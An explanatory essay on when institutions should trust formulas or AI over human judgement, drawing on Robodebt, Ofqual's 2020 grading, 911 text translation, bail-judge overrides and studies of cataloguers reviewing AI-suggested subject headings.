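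The arithmetic is correct, and averaging works for anyone who earns the same wage all year. But people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular. Uneven incomes are therefore common among claimants, unlike Meehl's broken leg, which was a rare exception to a formula that usually worked.

Before Robodebt, officials used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient" and alongside other information, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Robodebt was meant to apply it to more than 850,000 cases and collect over A$1 billion. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them and agreed to an A$1.2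 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Much of the blame fell on people. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Tribunals had repeatedly ruled against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the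 end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, but the government kept averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission also warned that more sophisticated automated systems could do even greater harm because of their speed and scale, and because they are harder to understand. A clerk working by hand could have produced the same false debt, but not for 400,000 people. But the method made the same mistake every time, so a single tribunal ruling was enough to reveal what was wrong with thousands of other cases. Officials kept using the method even after they knew what was wrong with it.

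Checking would have been slow, since few people keep payslips for five years. But even if each of the 850,000 cases had taken four hours of staff time at A$60 an hour, checking them all would have cost A$204 million, about a sixth of the settlement.

### Grades for exams that nobody sat

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The International Baccalaureate, whose grading algorithm Broussard criticised, also had to grade students who had sat no exams. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published a detailed account of its own grading method.

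According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, teachers submitted the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and ranked the students in order. The teachers' grades were optimistic. At A level, the exams that English students usually take at 18, the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but mostly replaced the grades. For A levels, the model worked like this:

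1. It started from the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in their exams at 16 than the earlier students had.
3. It handed out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

For very small groups the model relied more on the teachers' grades, because no statistical model could make a reliable prediction.

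This division of labour has something in common with the one Dawes favoured, since the teachers judged the students and a formula turned their judgements into grades. But a ranking shows who is ahead without showing by how much. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* gives the figures for one real class of 12:

| Grade | Teachers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 1 | 0 |
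| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 3 |
| Ungraded | 0 | 1 |

The model gave a B to the top student, whom the teachers had graded A*, and to the next student, whom they had graded C. The teachers knew about this three-grade gap, but the model could not use that knowledge. The teachers had been only slightly generous to the class as a whole, so Ofqual thought the top student's result looked anomalous.

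Before results day, Ofqual tried to identify bright students at historically low-attaining schools but concluded that it couldn't do so reliably, because an unusually high grade from a teacher might mean an exceptional student or a generous teacher. In a class of 37, the top student fell from A* to C, but the teachers' grades were on average 1.19 grades above the model's, and Ofqual thought some reduction was right. In a written statement to MPs, Ofqual (2020) estimated that the problem affected about 0.2% of grades. It had counted on appeals to correct them.

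The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.2%, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Four days after students received their results, following a public outcry, Ofqual announced that they would get whichever grade was higher, the teachers' or the model's. The share of A-level grades at A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019. It rose more at some types of school than at others:

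| Share of grades at A or above | 2019 exams | Model | Final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

The model had helped independent schools because they have more small classes, where the teachers' generous grades were kept. Going back to the teachers' grades did not remove this advantage, and the gap between the two groups grew from 26.7 to 28.9 percentage points. However, *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that the teachers' grades were about half a grade higher than usual but did not introduce any substantial new bias.

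Nobody knows which set of grades was more accurate, because there were no exam results to compare them with. When Ofqual tested its approach on 2019 data, it predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Teachers are also imprecise. An earlier study of 60,824 A-level results, which Ofqual reproduces, implies that teachers' estimates were exactly right 49% of the time and too high 36% of the time.

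Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had no chance to "affect their fate" in a fair test. The missing fact was how each student would have done, and an exam is the usual way of finding out. Ofqual had advised in March that socially distanced exams would be the best option.

### Emergency texts in Arabic and Nepali

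Sometimes the missing fact is what someone is trying to say. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an American city of 900,000 people that added automatic translation to its service for texting 911, the emergency number. The service advertises 55 languages. The city introduced texting as an extra option, and staff still prefer voice calls, for which it provides human interpreters. However, one local news report suggested that people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters".

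Court and Downing visited the call centre in September 2025 with two colleagues, who tried the tool in their own languages. Its Arabic support was designed only for Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. In Nepali, it recognised only the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

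The person texting gets no notice that a machine is translating, and can't see the translation or which language the software has detected. The dispatcher sees both the original and the translation but usually can't read the original, so neither person is well placed to notice a mistake. A human interpreter who is unsure what a caller means can ask. Court and colleagues recommend showing both people how the system translates their messages and letting users switch to a human interpreter at any point.

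This evidence comes from one call centre and a few test messages. It includes no error rate and no emergency in which a mistranslation hurt someone. Court and colleagues could not establish exactly which kind of model the service used, so the failures may be a poor guide to the best LLMs of late 2026, which might handle Nepali in Latin letters well. The call centre couldn't judge this either, because its supplier had provided no evaluation data.

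Court and colleagues compare the tool with qualified human interpreters, which is the right comparison for someone who can speak on the phone. Someone hiding from an attacker may only be able to text, and a rough translation could be much better than a message the dispatcher can't read. But the city could also have an interpreter read the texts, so the software is not its only option.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

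These cases seem to call for an official with the power to overrule the machine. American bail judges have that power. They decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often after seeing a risk score.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age and previous arrests to score each defendant's risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or getting arrested again. It then recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

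A judge might overrule the algorithm simply because they want to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of them would have committed misconduct, its rate is 17.5%, and the judge's choices made the result 2.5 percentage points worse.

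But the judge will have jailed some of the algorithm's 80, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can estimate this by comparing judges. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who released 80% saw a misconduct rate of 15.5%, and judges who released 90% saw 16.5%. Extending that trend to a judge who released all of them gives 17.5%. Angelova and colleagues did this for many cut-off scores and allowed for chance differences between judges.

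About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and not enough to warning signs noted in the defendant's report. They also reacted to irrelevant events. Their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points after a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

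A court can't let only the best 10% of judges overrule the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify that 10%. It could instead train judges to look for the facts that the better ones used.

The judges in the study generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting officials overrule a formula after reading a file, but weaker evidence about officials who talk to the person first.

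### Evidence from other courts

Algorithms did less well in a randomised trial in Wisconsin, reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The judge received a risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random, but not in others. Its recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about who should have to pay cash bail. Following the formula alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. An LLM working alone also did worse than the judge.

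These results conflict less with the bail study than they seem to. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases where the judge did not see its advice, while the judge required it in 25.2%. A formula can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still make more mistakes because somebody set its threshold too low. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in thresholds by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. A court choosing a system needs to test both the ranking and the threshold.

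*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, finds mixed results. The result most favourable to algorithms comes from a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which one model could cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. A second, less sophisticated model, which only imitated the judges' decisions, also reduced crime more than the judges did. Goldberg's models of psychologists' judgments similarly outperformed the psychologists.

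Officials sometimes overrule a formula because they have different aims. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high risk scores, and the public safety gains the designers expected did not appear, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). A judge may accept that young people reoffend more often and still think they deserve another chance. That is a legitimate reason at sentencing, though not in the bail court, where the law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct. But discretion can also allow prejudice. *Man and machine* reports that Virginia's judges tended to depart from the advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences.

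Fear of blame may also influence judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual rate, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Evidence from outside the courts also gives little support to frequent overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overruled a hiring test hired worse employees. In another study, when doctors departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat, they usually had no measurable justification. However, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

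### When to ask and when to follow the formula

A payslip that shows no wages for a fortnight is as decisive and easy to check as Meehl's hip cast, but a judge has to guess much more about what an out-of-state address means. The formula is usually the safer choice when most of the extra information is like that address and many similar cases have measurable outcomes.

An official can ask for a missing fact and still leave the decision to a fixed calculation. Robodebt's staff could have asked people for their fortnightly earnings and entered those figures into the same benefit calculation every time, which would have kept the decisions consistent and removed the false debts. The bail judges, by contrast, used their own judgement without asking the defendant anything.

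Sometimes nobody can get the missing fact in time. A dispatcher may have seconds to act on a text, and Ofqual couldn't hold the cancelled exams in August. Someone then has to decide who should bear the risk of a mistake. Ofqual had to give every student a grade, but a benefits office with no evidence about a particular fortnight can decline to raise a debt. A court that lacks evidence about a defendant faces a harder choice, because releasing or jailing the wrong person can do serious harm.

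It also matters when officials ask for missing facts. Ofqual planned to hear about unusual students through appeals, after they had received their grades and while universities were filling places. Robodebt's victims could go to a tribunal, but many people won't appeal because they trust the official figure or can't face the process. A ruling in one person's favour also left everyone else's debt in place until the government changed the method.

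## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Libraries promise to catch mistakes earlier than Robodebt's tribunals did, before a record reaches the catalogue. OCLC's software now suggests subject headings, but "Catalogers stay in full control", according to Information Today. Han recommended that trained cataloguers review AI models' records, but based this advice on a test that included no reviewers. Blueher objects to reviewing as a job, even if the review works. Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that human review often works badly, especially when a mistake looks plausible.

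### How a suggestion changes the check

When people accept a machine's suggestion too easily, it is partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see, and not necessarily because they are lazy.

Suppose software suggests three subject headings for *The Long Furrow*, an imaginary book on the history of the Women's Land Army: women in the Second World War, women farm workers, and food rationing. The book has plenty about growing food but almost nothing about rationing. It also has a long chapter on prisoners of war, which none of the headings covers.

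A cataloguer who starts with a blank record has to work out what the book is about. If software has already suggested a list of headings, the cataloguer is more likely to ask whether each one seems acceptable, which takes less reading. An incorrect heading such as "Rationing" may then get through, because it is an approved term and sounds right for a book about wartime farming. A misspelling would be easy to spot, but the cataloguer has to know what the chapters contain to reject "Rationing".

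The missing heading for prisoners of war is even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen is wrong. To find it, the cataloguer would have to do the subject analysis that the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Daniels had the same worry about starting from the AI tool's list for the Salween Peace Park book.

### Planted mistakes

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted mistakes in some of the figures, imitating ones that LLMs had made in earlier work. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

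| Planted mistake | Caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. Checking a title or date is like looking for the first two kinds of mistake, while checking a subject heading is more like looking for the third. Cataloguers know their rules better than these participants did, so they would presumably catch more. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so some of the misses may be due to the difficulty of the task rather than to the suggestions.

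Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct figures.

Wrong suggestions can mislead specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with a suggestion for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

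| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, and the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that made that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times either way. Expertise can evidently protect people from bad advice, but a library can't assume it always will.

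People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for subject headings, because checking one properly requires finding out what the book is about.

### When people and AI do better together

Broussard expects people and computers to do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this idea by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

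They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. The combination beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large improvement. But it did worse than the better of the two alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
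| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content was not statistically significant, although it differed significantly from the loss for choosing.

Two tasks suggest why it matters whether people or the AI are more accurate. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, and people who saw the AI's answers were 69% accurate. In the same set-up, people were 81% accurate at identifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they were 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Most of the bail judges who overruled their algorithm fit the same pattern.

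Choosing a subject heading mostly means picking from fixed options, and on tasks like that, people and software working together did worse on average. But cataloguers still do better than the software in published tests, so they may be closer to the people identifying birds. If software overtakes them, their corrections could start to make the headings worse. The results varied a lot between experiments, all of which predate today's models, so the averages can't predict what will happen in any one library.

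Studies of LLMs have found similar patterns. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with an LLM and 74% for those without. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that an LLM's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that the benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased.

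People may not know when their checking has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed a visible test, but when the code passed the tests and contained a hidden fault, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. A plausible but wrong catalogue heading is like the hidden fault, because the catalogue will accept it without an error.

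### The Library of Congress prototypes

*Toward Piloting Computational Description* describes several prototypes for reviewing AI suggestions, developed in the second phase of the Library of Congress experiment. The first displayed a draft record and the e-book, and the second added the underlying MARC fields. The third suggested names and subjects, gave a confidence level for each, and listed similar books so the cataloguer could see how colleagues had treated them.

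For the subject suggestions, an LLM first wrote a heading. Software converted it into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for approved headings with similar numbers. The cataloguer could pick one of these or reject them all. Matching against approved headings should prevent invented ones, but if the LLM's heading was wrong, the closest approved heading may also be wrong while looking plausible.

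In interviews beforehand, cataloguers had asked to see confidence scores and similar books. They hoped software could suggest subjects, but doubted it could catalogue subjects accurately and completely without expert review. About 12 cataloguers took part in testing across the project's first two phases, according to Schumann and colleagues. Caroline Saccucci, one of the project's leaders, said in the Library of Congress interview that she had expected them to be uneasy and was surprised by their "curiosity and an open mind".

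The testers were volunteers, so they may have liked AI more than their coworkers did. Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable views of AI missed more of its mistakes. Enthusiasm helps get staff to adopt a tool, but it isn't evidence that they will check its output well.

The reviewers rated each suggested subject as acceptable, too broad, too narrow or wrong, which measures the quality of the software's suggestions rather than the reviewers' ability to catch errors. The presentation has no count of the mistakes that reviewers missed, no comparison with cataloguers who had no suggestions, and no timings. People whose task is to rate suggestions may also look harder for faults than people trying to clear a backlog. The library planned to test the methods in real cataloguing workflows during the third phase, which began in August 2024.

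No controlled study appears to have timed cataloguers, or counted the errors in their records, with and without AI suggestions. A 2024 grant proposal published by IMLS, the US agency that funds libraries and museums, noted the lack of research on how cataloguers could use automatic results in practice. In *Cataloger acceptance and use of semiautomated subject recommendations*, Hahn had cataloguers judge whether suggestions were useful, which does not show whether the final records were better.

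Ex Libris' *What the Academic AI Impact Study shows about productivity* (2026) reports that AI reduced processing time by 70–80% at a university in Colombia. At an American university, the average time per record rose from 23 to 28 minutes, but the records gained summaries, contents notes and subject terms that staff might otherwise have left out. These figures are staff estimates from interviews with 11 people at eight institutions. The study did not count errors, and Clarivate, which sells the software, commissioned it.

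The time a tool saves means little without a count of the mistakes it lets through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests working out how long a mistake must take to deal with before it cancels the saving. A tool that saves 18 minutes per record saves 1,800 minutes over a hundred records. If it also lets through three more wrong records in that hundred, it is worth using only if each one takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

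### Wrong records in a catalogue of 100,000

The number of wrong records that enter a catalogue depends on how often the software is wrong and how many of its mistakes the reviewers miss:

Wrong records = number of records × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a library creates 100,000 records, each with one title and one subject heading. The Library of Congress project page gives about 85% accuracy for titles, and a 2024 Library of Congress presentation gives 46% for subjects. Combining those figures with the catch rates for mistyped figures and broken rules from the emissions experiment gives:

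| | Wrong in the drafts | Caught | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 15,000 | 82% | 2,700 |
| Subject headings | 54,000 | 31% | 37,260 |

The second row is probably too pessimistic, since some of the 54,000 headings would be reasonable alternatives and cataloguers should catch more than 31% of the errors. But even if they caught 70%, 16,200 wrong headings would remain.

Better software reduces the number of mistakes, but reviewers may also relax. These figures are invented:

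| Wrong in the drafts | Caught | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 2,000 |

Software that makes a quarter as many mistakes brings no improvement if reviewers catch 20% of them instead of 80%. But a lower catch rate can't cancel the gain once fewer than 4,000 drafts are wrong, because the catalogue then has fewer errors than it did at the start even if nobody checks the drafts.

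Reviewers also change headings that were right. Suppose 2,000 of a library's 100,000 draft records are wrong. If reviewers fix 20% of the wrong records and spoil 2% of the correct ones, they fix 400 and spoil 1,960. The catalogue would then have 1,560 more wrong records than it would without review.

A model in Lijo's paper shows that it is sensible for reviewers to relax somewhat. Suppose a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding an existing mistake in five minutes and an 86% chance in ten. A mistake takes 10 minutes to fix now or takes up 600 minutes later, so finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the chance that a mistake remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

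If the software is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer should spend about 16 minutes checking each record. If it is wrong 2% of the time, about four minutes is enough. In both cases, around 850 of the 100,000 records will still be wrong. Lijo concludes that a better model speeds up the work without making the final records more accurate. Accuracy improves only when the software's own error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

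Reviewers miss errors when they relax too soon. A reviewer who believes the software is wrong 2% of the time, when the true figure is 20%, will check for four minutes and leave about 8,500 wrong records. A manager who counts records per hour will think this reviewer is the best on the team. The library may never notice the harm, because it falls on readers who can't find a book.

Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a mistake through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment did not test people, for whom the evidence is mixed. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom described checking at first, then becoming "mindless" once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. *Flow-by-Flow*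 (2026) cites research showing that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults. But Beck and colleagues found that people were no less careful after seeing three correct suggestions than after three wrong ones. A cataloguer sees far more than three suggestions in a week, so a longer test might give a different result.

### Ways to make review work better

The cataloguer could choose headings before seeing the software's. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combining separate diagnoses from people and AI gave better results than either group alone, because they made different mistakes. Had the people seen the AI's answers first, they might have copied some of its mistakes.

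Judging first doesn't stop people from deferring to the machine afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, others because they trusted it more than themselves. A library could instead have software compare the two lists and send only the disagreements to a second cataloguer. This would take more staff time than ordinary cataloguing, so it makes little sense for a whole backlog.

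A library that uses software to catalogue 100,000 books could have cataloguers independently describe a sample of them. If they describe 400 books and find that the software was wrong on 40, its error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The cataloguers need to make their own records before seeing the software's, because reviewers who caught only 31% of the mistakes would put the rate at about 3%. The German National Library already checks samples, but its librarians see the software's headings as they rate them.

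Sampling shows how much checking the remaining records need, but it doesn't correct them. Lijo calculates that a library would need 352 correct records in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. The sample would have to match the kind of records the library planned to stop checking, since accuracy on modern e-books is little evidence of accuracy on sixteenth-century dissertations.

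Software can also direct reviewers to doubtful records, but they should check other records too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for mistakes in US food aid payments. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, between 17 and 21 states and other jurisdictions reached the target, depending on how well the AI detected errors. When staff also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 25 to 27 did.

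Labels are easy to add but have less evidence behind them. Ex Libris's cataloguing system tags AI-generated drafts in the cataloguer's list, according to *Cataloguing with AI in Alma* (2025). When Schumann and colleagues interviewed Library of Congress staff in 2024, the library was still considering whether to tell other libraries that software had made a record and what the software's confidence level was. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

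A label may therefore do little to make reviewers more alert. It is still useful because a library that later discovers a fault can use it to find the affected records and keep unchecked ones out of its training data. Labelling each field would work better than labelling the whole record, since a cataloguer may correct the title without checking the subject.

Making hidden mistakes visible may be the most promising approach, since the programmers readily noticed faults that caused a test to fail. *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool* describes how the tool marks invented headings in red. Software could also flag subdivisions in the wrong order, or show the page that led it to suggest a topic. In Lijo's model, making mistakes quicker to find reduces the number that get through, while making the software more accurate mostly saves time.

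These checks would help less with the missing heading on prisoners of war. A second program could list long chapters whose topics have no heading, and the cataloguer could decide which topics matter. But that program might overlook the same chapter, especially if it used the same model or opening pages as the first. Cataloguing a sample independently would at least show how often this happens.

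## Whether the belief drives decisions to automate

Libraries are adopting cataloguing software, although nobody appears to have measured how many of its mistakes their reviewers miss. Calling this technochauvinism implies that managers chose the software because they assumed technology was better. They might instead have been short of money, or the software might have come with a system they already used.

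If the belief drives decisions to automate, we would expect institutions to adopt software without a proper trial, because managers see little need to test what they already think is better. We would also expect them to skip the comparison with a non-technical option, such as hiring another cataloguer, and to look for better software when the first system fails instead of returning the work to people.

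Other motives can produce the same behaviour. A library that isn't allowed to fill a post gains nothing by comparing software with a new cataloguer. The Australian government kept Robodebt going after tribunals had ruled against its method, but it also hoped to collect over A$1 billion. It is therefore more revealing to ask what would make an institution change course:

| Reason for automating | What should change the decision |
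|---|---|
| Belief that technology is better | Very little, since each failure looks like a reason to buy better software |
| Tight budget | Money for staff, or software that costs more than they do |
| Backlog | Clearing the backlog |
| Pressure from a vendor | A contract that lets the library refuse the software |
| Reluctance to waste past spending | A new director who did not approve the original purchase |

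The ideal evidence would come from libraries that had to choose between software and staff and could afford either. Nobody appears to have collected it, so the available evidence is less direct.

### What AI executives and investors write

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for the belief in texts by people who run or fund AI companies. From a list of 19, Pérez-Urbina chose the seven who had written most about the effects of technology on society, and analysed two texts by each. Four were executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, were investors.

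Technochauvinism is one of four parts of the "doctrine" in the title. The others are solutionism, an almost religious faith in technology, and a habit of seeing social problems as technical ones. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences in each text. A sentence counted as technochauvinist if it treated technology as always the answer, as objective and superior, or as the main driver of progress. Other labels recorded how the author responded to worries about AI.

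Pérez-Urbina then scored each text by counting the labels per 1,000 words, giving double weight to the most important ones, and subtracting the points against the doctrine from the points for it. In one example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences about technology driving progress, which count double, and four about efficiency, which count once. That is three and two per 1,000 words, or 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. Dismissive or technical responses to worries add two points and statements against the doctrine subtract five, for a final score of 5.

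On average, the texts moderately favoured the doctrine, but their scores varied widely. Andreessen's two texts were strongly and one-sidedly for it, as was an essay in which Altman promised "shared prosperity to an unimaginable degree". Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, and each then offered a response that favoured technology, such as a technical fix.

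This scoring makes it hard to tell excessive faith in technology from reasonable confidence. Answering a worry with a counter-argument raises a text's technochauvinism score even if the argument is sound, and so does proposing a technical fix for a problem that needs one. The most common technochauvinist label, technology as the driver of progress, is also closer to technological determinism than to technochauvinism. A text could score highly without comparing a computer with a person doing the same job.

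Pérez-Urbina reports that enthusiasm rose after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. But only Khosla and Pichai wrote one text before the launch and one after it. Taneja wrote both texts before it, and the other four authors wrote both after it. Pichai moved from slightly against the doctrine in 2020 to strongly for it in 2025, and Khosla from neutral in 2017 to strongly for it in 2024. Two people are weak evidence of a trend, especially as Pichai's first text argued for regulating AI and the second celebrated an international summit.

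Four of the five texts with the most quasi-religious language also date from the later period. But ten of all 14 texts do, so chance would put three or four of the top five there. The texts most critical of the doctrine, by Amodei and Suleyman, also appeared after the launch. This fits polarisation better than a general rise, and Pérez-Urbina reports polarisation too.

Pérez-Urbina cautions that authors adapt what they write to their audience, and doesn't claim to show that the texts affected anyone's decisions. All seven authors had a financial stake in AI, so their enthusiasm could reflect belief, salesmanship or both.

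In March 2023, 18 of the 19 people on Pérez-Urbina's list did not sign an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But in September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and three others on the list, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

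Under Pérez-Urbina's scheme, legislation would count against the doctrine because it is a non-technical solution. But someone may want to slow AI down because they expect it to outperform people at almost everything. The calls are therefore good evidence that these leaders see dangers in AI, but not that they have stopped thinking it superior.

### Whether people prefer algorithms

Experiments can show whether people with no stake in the industry commonly prefer computers. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to tie a bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

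*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite tendency. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guess after seeing a second estimate. They moved further towards that estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, although the advice was the same. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

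These findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies and concluded that people tend to favour AI when they think it is more capable than a person and they don't think the task calls for personal treatment. Otherwise they tend to prefer a person. That is close to Broussard's advice to choose the tool by the task, although people may be wrong about what the AI can do.

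A library director who has seen only a vendor's demonstration is much like Logg's participants, while a cataloguer who corrects the software's headings all week is closer to Dietvorst's. They could disagree about buying the software without either having a general view of technology. This is a guess, because the experiments did not involve libraries, but it would explain some of the tension between managers and cataloguers.

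### How libraries adopt AI

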